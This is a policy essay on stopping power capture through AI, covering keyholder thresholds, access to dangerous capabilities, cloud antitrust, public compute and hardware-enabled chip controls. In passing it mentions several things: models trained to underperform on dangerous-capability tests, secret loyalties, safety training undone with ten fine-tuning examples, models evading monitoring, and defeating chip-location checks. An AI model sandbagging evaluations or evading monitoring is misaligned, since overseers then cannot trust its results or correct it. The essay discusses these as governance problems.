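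Nuclear engineers have long dealt with backup systems that fail together. Guidance used by the US nuclear regulator groups components that are likely to fail together, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. By analogy, a designer should ask whether keyholders have the same employer, approval software, government or source of income. If one chief executive can dismiss all five vice-presidents who hold keys, the protection they provide is closer to that of one keyholder than of five independent ones.

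Strict rules can also stop people from doing things they ought to do. In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, Schneier (2025) reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an online election because decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees, and one had lost his. The association decided to rerun the vote with a threshold of two out of three, which protects against one lost key but lets two trustees collude. A threshold of three out of five would have protected against two lost keys and two colluding trustees.

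Being unable to repair a model during an attack might do far more harm than having to rerun an election. Keyholders can also withhold consent deliberately. Under a three-of-five rule, any three of them can block a decision and demand something in return. Different thresholds for different actions could reduce this danger. For example, two keyholders could pause a model for a day, three could authorise a copy of the weights, and four could replace a keyholder.

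### Who should hold a dangerous capability

Some AI capabilities, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers, are dangerous even in the hands of people who mean well. A designer can give access to nobody, to one actor, to several accountable actors or to the public. Each choice affects both the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation, in which terrorists or hostile states obtain the capability.

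Public access protects best against one group having an exclusive advantage, but it also creates the greatest risk of proliferation. Giving access to nobody avoids both problems only if the guardrails hold against everyone, including the company's leaders. An executive who can get around them has exclusive access, and others may wrongly believe that nobody has any.

Forethought argues most strongly against giving only one actor access to a capability, because nobody else can match what the holder does with it, or perhaps even recognise it. Adding a few accountable holders would add some risk of leaks, since the capability could leak from more than one place, but it would also give each holder others who can detect and resist misuse. The holders must be as independent as good keyholders, because three agencies that all obey the same president provide little protection against him.

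The right tier depends on the capability:

- **Military research.** Forethought opposes wide access and wants both the executive and the legislature to oversee the work. Private companies should not develop weapons that could enable a coup without government supervision. Overseers should judge a factory by what it could make, since an automated plant for general-purpose drones might switch to weapons quickly and discreetly.
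- **Cyber operations.** Access should start with the people who secure critical systems, especially those of AI developers, the armed forces and the bodies that oversee them. It can widen once they have repaired the most important weaknesses. Several parties should monitor even defensive work, because someone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of fixing it.
- **AI research.** Employees on several teams, auditors and outside evaluators should all have access. No small group should have a much better model than they do, or much more compute to run it, because that lead would help it hide secret loyalties.
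- **Strategy and persuasion.** Even if these are public, as Forethought prefers, equal access to a model may mean little when only one actor has enough chips to get the best results from it.

AI research is particularly hard to police just by having the AI refuse suspicious requests, because a request to train a model without guardrails could come from a saboteur or from someone running a legitimate safety test. Forethought suggests allowing such work by default, logging it, and later comparing it with the person's official duties. Alternatively, the AI could refuse until several people approve the work. Projects that use more compute would need more approvals and closer review, because they are more likely to produce something dangerous that others cannot detect.

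### Racing, accidents and theft

Sharing power among several developers could make AI more dangerous. Companies that fear losing to a competitor may skimp on safety or refuse to slow down when they most need to. Each additional project also adds another chance of a disastrous mistake. If five projects each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 10%. A single careless developer is enough to cause an accident, whereas an attacker has to corrupt three of the five keyholders.

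Forethought's note on a single Western project accepts that merging projects would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments can limit racing between separate companies by regulating them. Competition can also improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers with safer products, provided customers want safety and can recognise it.

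The effect on a race between countries is even less clear. Pooling American compute could give the United States a larger lead over China, and therefore more time to slow down later. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. The effect on theft is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would attract more serious attacks.

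Forethought calls the overall effect of centralising "very unclear", but tentatively guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power further. A central project could have internal checks, but its leaders could abandon them more easily than they could get rid of real competitors.

Every new project raises the risk of an accident, but Davidson expects much of the protection against coups to come from having a second project. Together, these are reasons to prefer a few capable, regulated rivals to either one project or dozens. Davidson told AXRP that several regulated projects would probably minimise the risk of a coup, but that even a carefully designed single project could improve on the current situation, because company leaders now face so few constraints.

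Another option is shared control of a single project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting power for each country and an explicit time limit. The need for members' consent would replace competition as the source of friction. Success would depend on whether the members remained independent of the country hosting the data centres, and whether the project ended on time.

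### Can decentralised bodies do the job?

Some campaigners want to move control of AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. *When Decentralization Fails*, a Cosmos Institute essay on the history of this idea, objects that supporters rarely explain who belongs to a community or how to settle disputes between communities. The people who come to public consultations are often activists, academics and professional participants, so an organised minority can take over. Community-owned models would also need someone to pay for compute, set technical standards and prevent larger companies from absorbing them, and voluntary agreement between communities doesn't provide the money or authority to do this.

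Cosmos Institute proposes overlapping institutions, each with limited powers. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe AI tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could buy from another company. An AI company would then have to satisfy all of them rather than win over a single regulator.

The essay draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. Many of their arrangements failed. In those that lasted, the people who made the rules used the resource themselves and lived with the consequences, and they had several overlapping ways to monitor and enforce the rules. Farmers in eastern Spain, for instance, allocate water through local associations, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them.

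The comparison with AI is imperfect. One reader of the essay pointed out that Ostrom's communities wanted to preserve the resource they used, whereas taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. It is therefore safer to let a professional body refuse a product for its own members than to let it ban the product for everyone.

Cosmos Institute also admits that no number of such bodies can end the concentration among frontier developers. They let people who use AI give or withhold consent and leave, but they do not create a capable rival. Konwinski wants to create one through a research commons with frontier-scale compute, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. It might still employ independent researchers who could find those laboratories' mistakes, which would make it more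 useful as a check on them than as a replacement.

### Slowing the careful and sparing the ruthless

A scrupulous company may wait for every approval while a less scrupulous one goes ahead. If the scrupulous company falls behind as a result, its restraint has helped the actor most likely to abuse power. Forethought also acknowledges that burdensome rules are harder to introduce and give a leader who wants to remove them a respectable excuse.

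Governments can impose the same requirements on every developer through legislation or their own purchasing contracts. Until they do, a company acting alone should start with measures that impose little burden, such as logging and fingerprinting the weights. It can reserve slow approvals for a few rare and dangerous actions. If a safeguard takes almost none of researchers' time, a leader will find it hard to justify abolishing it. These rules would not bind thieves or foreign governments, so a country that relies on consent and delay at home also needs strong security around the weights.

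A rule that binds everyone equally can still block too much. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that American independence was illegal under British law. An AI army that always enforced existing law might prevent any similar break, however many people supported it. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule could lock in too much. He suggested that AI systems might follow the ruling they would expect from judges acting in good faith. Forethought warns against making AI systems obey whatever a committee decides, because the committee could then stage a coup itself.

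## Spreading the ownership and rental of compute

Competition authorities already have powers over deals between chip companies, cloud companies and AI developers, so a government that wanted to spread compute would probably start with those powers. Stronger measures, such as splitting up cloud companies or building public data centres, need new laws or a lot of money.

### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

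In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The parties to a large deal must notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days before completing it, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents. To block the deal, officials must persuade a court. The law also covers minority stakes, so it can apply to a cloud company's investment in an AI developer.

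In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers promised to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff did not recommend a case against anyone, but they warned that these terms could limit other developers' access to compute, make switching expensive, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical information.

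Two months later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no merger to review. Lawyers can therefore keep a partnership outside merger law by leaving out votes and board seats and putting the important terms in a supply contract.

Investment ties among AI and computing companies have multiplied. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested billions in Anthropic and sell it computing, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper. Nvidia has also invested in most of the smaller specialist cloud companies and in Intel, a rival chipmaker. A former FTC litigator argues in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* that hyperscalers are using controlling stakes to make the industry serve their infrastructure.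 But whether a stake gives control is often disputed.

Purchases of small companies can also escape review. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that the European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. When Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software distributes work among AI chips, Run:ai's turnover was below that threshold. The Commission reviewed the deal anyway, after Italy referred it, and Nvidia challenged its right to do so in court. The ruling, due in December 2026, will affect how easily the Commission can review purchases of companies that matter more than their revenue suggests, such as Hugging Face, which Nvidia plans to buy.

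A legislature could close both gaps by basing the trigger on compute. For example, companies might have to report any contract that supplies a quarter of a frontier developer's compute, even if no shares change hands.

### Separating clouds from AI developers

Merger review does not break up existing corporate groups. Google designs chips, rents them to competitors and trains its own frontier models, and merger law does not stop it from giving its own models priority. Structural separation would forbid one company to own both a compute rental business and a model developer. A court can order it after a company loses a monopoly case, or a legislature can impose it on a whole industry, as Congress did when it barred railways from owning coal mines.

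Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) proposes a US law that would separate the rental of computing infrastructure from AI models and most software that depends on that infrastructure. An agency would sort the hundreds of cloud products into one side or the other, but the duty to separate would apply even if the agency had not finished. Each parent company would sell or spin off its cloud business, and the two resulting companies could not share staff or directors.

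That proposal exempts private clouds, which serve only their owner. Meta, which builds data centres for its own AI, would be unaffected. The exemption would also let Google comply by keeping all its chips for itself instead of renting them to outsiders. This would be worse for Anthropic, which rents from Google, than having no law.

The broader rule in *After the AI Crash* would close that route by barring AI developers from owning data centres, chip businesses or power generation. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip division. Amazon would split into a retailer and a cloud company, and the cloud company could not keep stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI would leave its data-centre joint ventures, Nvidia would sell its stakes in dozens of AI companies, and SpaceX would probably have to undo its merger with xAI.

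Neither version guarantees that a separated cloud company would treat developers fairly. It could sign a long exclusive contract with its former sister company and restore most of the old arrangement. The broader rule would also make every developer dependent on cloud companies for compute, so it makes most sense alongside a duty on those companies to rent it out.

Separation would be harmful if it cut off investment. Hyperscalers pay for much of their AI construction with profits from search, shopping and office software, and an independent cloud company would not have that income. Ramzanali replies that shareholders might gain, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than its parts would be worth separately. Some customers might also prefer a cloud company that does not compete with them. Both effects are plausible, but total spending on compute could still fall.

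### Renting on equal terms

An equal-access law would regulate how compute owners treat their customers without changing who owns the compute. In its full form, it would require owners to serve anyone with a lawful and reasonable request and ban them from treating similar customers differently. Ramzanali's version covers price, service quality and access. It would also stop cloud companies from reserving scarce chips for favoured customers and make them publish their policies on discounts, priority and refusals. Publication matters because preferential access and opaque pricing are "hard to observe but easy to weaponize", according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

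According to Ramzanali's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026), the principle goes back to at least 1846, when Samuel Morse's telegraph company had a rule to serve customers in order of arrival, except in public emergencies. But American courts have become reluctant to make companies deal with their competitors, so a general duty to do so would need a new statute.

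Without one, an authority has to show that a particular company abused its power. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all base server processors on Arm's technology, and Arm now competes in data-centre chips itself. Bologa describes the concern as Arm using its control over essential designs to help itself in that market. If the FTC proved this, it could seek an order requiring Arm to license its designs on fair terms. But having a monopoly is not in itself illegal, and such cases often take years.

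Equal access is hardest to define when chips are scarce. Renting chips first come, first served would favour a developer rich enough to reserve whole data centres years ahead, and an auction would favour the highest bidder. Neither would stop OpenAI or Anthropic from steadily taking a larger share of the world's compute. To keep smaller rivals in business, a regulator would have to reserve some capacity for them or cap the share that any one customer can rent.

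A cloud company could also get around the rule by claiming that two customers are not alike. It might offer its best price only to customers with exactly the chips, location and contract length that its own AI division uses. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, which built coding software on Anthropic's models, shows how such disputes arise. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Because Anthropic also sold a competing coding tool, a regulator would have had to decide whether Anthropic was protecting itself from OpenAI or harming a competitor. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes banning unjust discrimination by model providers too.

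### When competitors rent to each other voluntarily

Anthropic already rents compute from SpaceXAI, which trains competing models, although no law obliged SpaceXAI to agree. Epoch AI puts the first data centre, Colossus 1, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The arrangement has grown since May. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* that Anthropic will pay about $3 billion a month from December, and up to about $120 billion through 2029.

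The deal makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon and Google. It also gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep supplying a competitor, since Anthropic provided about 35% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, and Anthropic would struggle to replace 300,000 H100-equivalents in three months.

Voluntary rental is good evidence that rivals will share compute when doing so is profitable, but it offers weak protection against one of them trying to get permanently ahead. A regulator could strengthen that protection by requiring a supplier that competes with its customer to give a year's notice before ending the rental, while letting the customer leave sooner.

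### Limits on exclusive contracts

A cloud company can use an exclusive contract to stop a developer from buying compute elsewhere, and a developer can use one to secure all of a supplier's chips. In the United States, an authority or an injured competitor can challenge such a contract under the Sherman Act. A court then defines the market, estimates how much of it the contract closes to competitors, and weighs the harm against any benefits.

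American courts have usually required an exclusive contract to close off around 40% of the market before finding it illegal. OpenAI, which rented more compute than any other AI developer, used only about 11% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so an exclusive contract for all the compute it used would fall far short of that threshold. An authority would have a better chance if it could persuade the court to count only clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

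Companies can also get much of the effect of an exclusive contract without signing one. Cloud companies give start-ups free credits when the start-ups are choosing their software and suppliers, and offer large discounts to customers who commit to future spending. Some investments in AI developers have come partly as credits. *How to Regulate the Cloud* proposes banning credits and committed-spending discounts altogether, but this would also take free compute away from small companies that badly need it.

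A ban on all long contracts would do more damage, because lenders rely on them. For example, Meta arranged for a separate company to borrow the money for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, backed by Meta's promise to buy its services. An authority could allow such promises but prohibit clauses that stop the customer from using other suppliers. It could also let customers sublet chips and require them to release any they leave idle.

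### How much a public computer could do

The preceding measures redistribute access to privately owned compute. If its legislature approves the money, a government can also buy its own compute, choose an operator such as a national laboratory, and decide who gets to use it. At least nine countries have public AI programmes, according to Vanderbilt's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

Three of the largest public supercomputers running at the end of 2025 were Isambard-AI in Britain, JUPITER in Germany, which the EU helped to fund, and El Capitan in the United States. Their operators publish the number of chips, and each chip has about the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100. The last column gives the time each machine would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations if the whole machine were used for nothing else and ran at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. California's frontier AI law applies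 above that number of operations.

| Machine or fleet | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's fleet | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | about 5,400 | 0.3% | 18 months |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 1.4% | 4 months |
| El Capitan | about 44,000 | 2.5% | 2 months |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 68% | 2.5 days |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 100% | 40 hours |

The times for Anthropic and OpenAI are theoretical, since neither company could use all its scattered data centres for one run. The comparison also overstates how much computing power the public machines offer any one project, because many scientists share them. El Capitan is used mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons. American academics depend instead on the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which provides public machines and commercial cloud services.

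A public computer could still help check private developers. JUPITER could train one large model in a few months if researchers had the data and methods, and even Isambard-AI could run open-weight models and test companies' safety claims. Neither could support the thousands of experiments that go into a frontier model, or serve hundreds of millions of users.

Planned public machines would narrow the gap only if private companies stopped adding chips. Britain aims to expand its public AI capacity twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what OpenAI had in 2025. The EU has planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched 2.5 H100s, the five together would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Anthropic's fleet could be many times larger by the time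 the gigafactories open, and private companies would probably own part of them.

A leading company can outgrow a public compute programme, so it has no need to evade it. It may even profit from the programme if the government gives researchers credits for commercial clouds, because they will spend those credits with the same few suppliers. *After the AI Crash* records that critics of the American plan raised this objection. A government that buys its own machines avoids the cloud companies but usually still depends on Nvidia.

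### What a collapse in investment would do

Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse in AI investment like those that hit the railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). Many companies had borrowed heavily to lay track before they had enough traffic to pay for it. After the panic of 1873, stronger companies and financiers took over bankrupt lines, and J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised many of them. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track (Princeton CITP, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*).

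AI could consolidate in a similar way. If revenue fell short of lenders' expectations, the smaller cloud companies would have trouble refinancing their debts and might have to sell their data centres cheaply. Hyperscalers had more than $350 billion in cash and other liquid assets in early 2026, and AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that their wealth lets them survive losses that would ruin others. Five of them already own 71% of the world's AI compute. If they bought half of the rest, they would own about 85%, and developers would have fewer companies to rent from.

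Credit was already tightening in autumn 2026. In *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, Parekh reports that worldwide AI borrowing fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. He puts AI investment at 3.6% of US GDP, compared with 2.2% for railways at their peak. But Fortune puts railway spending in the early 1870s at nearly 5% of GDP, so it is not clear which boom was larger.

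A collapse may not be close, and it might not follow the same course. Ramzanali told the Senate in July that investment was in the trillions of dollars while revenue was in the tens of billions. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic alone was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in revenue by May, and Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in the year to the third quarter. The hyperscalers might also be too short of cash to buy their competitors, since Amazon spent $42 billion more than it took in over the preceding twelve months.

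Bankrupt AI companies would also leave less behind than bankrupt railways did, because chips may be out of date in a few years, while track lasted for decades. The buildings and power connections would keep their value, however. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be a more useful legacy, because others could build on them after their developers failed.

### Preparing before a crash

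Authorities would have little time to act during a wave of bankruptcies. In the United States, the usual waiting period before a merger falls from 30 days to 15 when a bankruptcy court oversees the sale. A buyer can also defend a harmful merger by showing that the target is about to fail and that no buyer that poses less danger to competition has made a reasonable offer. An authority that opposes a sale to a hyperscaler therefore needs another buyer ready.

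That buyer could be the government. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress authorise national laboratories and state computing centres to buy bankrupt data centres, taking care not to bid up the price. The laboratories and centres would need money, technical staff and a power supply before the auctions began. Even one large data centre would greatly expand a national programme, because today's public machines are much smaller. Colossus 1, for instance, has more than twelve times JUPITER's capacity.

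Governments should also decide in advance whom they would rescue. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges them to prepare to refuse to bail out the largest companies. *After the AI Crash* also opposes bailouts, but says that any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma objects that government stakes weaken market discipline and would inflate the bubble. A government that owned shares in a leading developer would also lose money whenever it helped a competitor, which would weaken its incentive to regulate impartially.

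The 2008 banking crisis is a warning against delaying these measures. Congress wrote its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, quickly after the crash, and the largest American banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission in the 1990s, admits that policymakers did not adequately anticipate the dot-com boom and bust. AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) reports that he now wants a bipartisan, expert commission for AI. Ramzanali wants Congress to investigate AI companies' financing immediately, including the practice of investing in customers who use the money to buy the investor's products.

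### Would spreading compute weaken a country?

Defenders of large cloud companies argue that size makes computing cheaper and better. A company with many customers can keep its chips busy because demand from different customers peaks at different times, and Google can design its chips and models to suit each other. High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* argues that vertical separation would be new to the cloud industry and would not solve its problems.

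Most of these savings do not depend on the cloud company owning an AI developer. Separation would leave every data centre intact, and its new owner could still serve many customers. The loss would be greater in chip design, where engineers might have to share plans with another company. Such cooperation is possible, since Anthropic trains models on chips that Amazon and Google designed, but both companies are also investors in Anthropic.

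The argument about foreign rivals is harder to answer. In a passage that Lockwood quotes in notes on public AI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI that authoritarian governments use to expand their power. On that view, anything that slows the leading American companies helps China. But changing who owns the chips would not move them abroad, and the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022.

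Concentration also creates security risks. *How to Regulate the Cloud* points out that Russian hackers who broke into US government networks through SolarWinds software then exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud and reached the Defense, Energy and Treasury departments. When so many institutions use the same three clouds, one flaw or outage can disable many of them at once.

The disagreement, then, is about whether slower investment would be good or bad. *After the AI Crash* argues that it would be good, because separate companies would build more cautiously, which would reduce waste and make the crash smaller. Someone who thinks the American lead is fragile would count the same slowdown as a serious loss. A government unsure which view is right could begin with notice periods, published prices and limits on exclusivity. It could relax these rules if building slowed, whereas reversing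 a break-up would be much harder.

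## Controls built into chips and data centres, and who holds the keys

A government can also leave chips with their present owners and regulate how the owners use them. The mildest rules require developers to report large training runs. The most ambitious would be built into the chip, which would stop working if its owner broke the rules. Somebody has to write these built-in rules and approve changes to them, and anyone who could use them to stop every chip would have more power over AI than any cloud company has now.

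### Thresholds that count training operations

Legislators often use the number of operations used in training as a rough measure of a model's abilities, because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or started to, counts as a frontier developer, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most demanding duties, according to National Law Review.

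Under SB 53, companies devise their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check that evidence (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the compute figures are hard to check. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed European, American and British policy and found that all three relied on figures that developers report themselves.

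A disclosure in December 2026 cast doubt on the number in California's law. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His operation counts include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

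SB 53 still covers Anthropic if the company has trained at least one larger model, which Kaplan's wording allows. But any duty that applies to each frontier model would miss most of the year's Claude releases, and a new company that matched Anthropic's efficiency might never reach the law's compute threshold. A secretive project could then own one of the world's best models without having to report to California. The LessWrong post raises a similar worry about international agreements, since some plans assume that monitors can watch every cluster capable of training a dangerous model. JUPITER, the German public supercomputer, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, so monitors would have to watch every machine of its size.

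### How the thresholds wear away

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they reduced it sixfold every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the EU's threshold too.

Developers can also build on finished models by fine-tuning them, reusing their components or enlarging them. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute. But if someone trains a small new model on a large one's answers, a regulator has to decide whether to count the large model's compute too. Some important changes need almost no compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

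A third method is to use more compute when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute to answer. None of the thresholds it reviews places any obligation on this extra compute. The omission matters for capture because running models this way favours whoever has the most chips.

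Lowering the threshold would cover more models but also more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about a hundredth of what he said leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his concern that it would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. JUPITER could perform that much computation in 12 days, so the rule would extend well beyond the largest companies. Other researchers had recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, which would now exempt most of the 2026 Claude models from the presumption. California's technology department must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the state's definitions, according to the state's entry for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

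A rule can avoid some of these problems by applying to the company instead of the model. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in a year and had trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it. The first limit would cap the share of compute that a developer may use for frontier research. The second would make the developer wait before using a new model to automate that research, though it could sell the model to customers in the meantime.

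The waiting period would directly reduce exclusive access, since customers could use a model before the developer could use it to build the next one. The cap would slow every developer but keep them in the same order. A 20% cap applied to fleets at the end of 2025 would have left OpenAI about 350,000 H100-equivalents for research and SpaceXAI about 120,000. Either could raise its allowance by buying more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill, and notes that the government would decide how the limits change over time. That discretion would be valuable to anyone who wanted to favour one developer.

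OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan replied with evidence that loss can miss large improvements. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI research it does. These assess what matters more directly than loss does, but outsiders would find them harder to check.

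### Checking customers and locations

A government could require cloud companies to verify who owns a customer, who runs it and why it wants the chips, much as banks must know who their customers are. Ansari describes a version in which the cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings as the total approaches a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could evade this by dividing the work among several clouds or countries, unless the providers shared their records.

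Identity checks have a bigger weakness against the largest actors. Google and Meta own data centres, so no cloud provider would check them there, and the rule would bind OpenAI and Anthropic more tightly because they rent computing power. It would also give cloud companies more information about developers, and some cloud companies compete with those developers.

Location checks have the narrower purpose of keeping exported chips away from forbidden buyers. The US Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as inspections, companies' own assurances and electronic signals. In one kind of electronic check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than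 light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The check fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a computer near the server.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could build them. By 9 December 2026 the House had put the bill into its final version of the annual defence act, and Congress was expected to pass it within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). Even a perfect location check would not show what a company does with chips in its own registered data centre.

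### How flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would work

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a second processor, the guarantee processor, to each AI chip or small group of chips. It would check how the owner uses them and could prove the result to someone else. Suppose that a developer has promised a regulator to keep a training run below 10²⁶ operations:

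1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor in one enclosure. The guarantee processor holds a secret key for signing statements, and any attempt to open the enclosure erases the key. The manufacturer can also have the enclosure destroy the chip.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which counts the operations in the run.
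3. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips exchange signed messages and add up their counts.
4. If the total reaches the limit, they block further training. This step is optional, and the owner can use the system for proof alone.
5. When the run ends, they sign a statement that it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator checks the signature without seeing the exact total, the data or the weights.

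The statement covers only the chips in the system. A developer could do part of the training elsewhere and bring in partly trained weights, so the regulator also needs a list of other chips and a record of where the starting weights came from.

The same method could run a safety test on a hidden model and sign the score. But a company might have trained the model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues think the hardware might be able to prove that no such training took place, but that doing so without revealing private details would be very difficult. An auditor looking for secret loyalties would face a similar difficulty.

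The rules are software, so the keyholders can change them. In the simplest arrangement, engineers publish the new version for inspection, the keyholders sign it, and each guarantee processor checks the signatures before installing it. The keyholders could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. To keep security flaws from going unpatched, a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

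The hardware could also spread access to AI. A developer could send an encrypted model to chips in another country, whose government could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues suggest making this access irrevocable, so that the developer could not withdraw it during a dispute. That would protect against exclusive access, provided nobody else could stop the chips by withholding an update.

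### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari rates 20 hardware controls by how close they are to use. These five show how quickly readiness falls as the controls move from the data centre into the chip:

| Control | Readiness, April 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Available now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Available now if the cloud company cooperates | Owners may disguise their work |
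| Power monitoring | Available now for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

Some components of the full design already exist. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them too easily for a regulator to rely on them. Open-source designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, could be a starting point for the guarantee processor. Nobody has yet combined these parts in an enclosure that can withstand attacks by a hostile state.

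Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to deploy them widely, according to an estimate Ansari cites. If work started in early 2027, the controls would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, if recent growth continued, chips sold before 2026 would be a small share of the world's compute. But they would still amount to more than eleven times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so inspectors would need to track them too.

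Ansari thinks AI chips could meet the same standard as the seals nuclear inspectors use, which show when someone has opened them. He argues that the hardware does not have to be impossible to break. This approach would suit a treaty whose members are willing to respond to evidence of tampering, but it would be less effective against a leader who already expects everyone to know what he is doing.

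### Who could stop the chips

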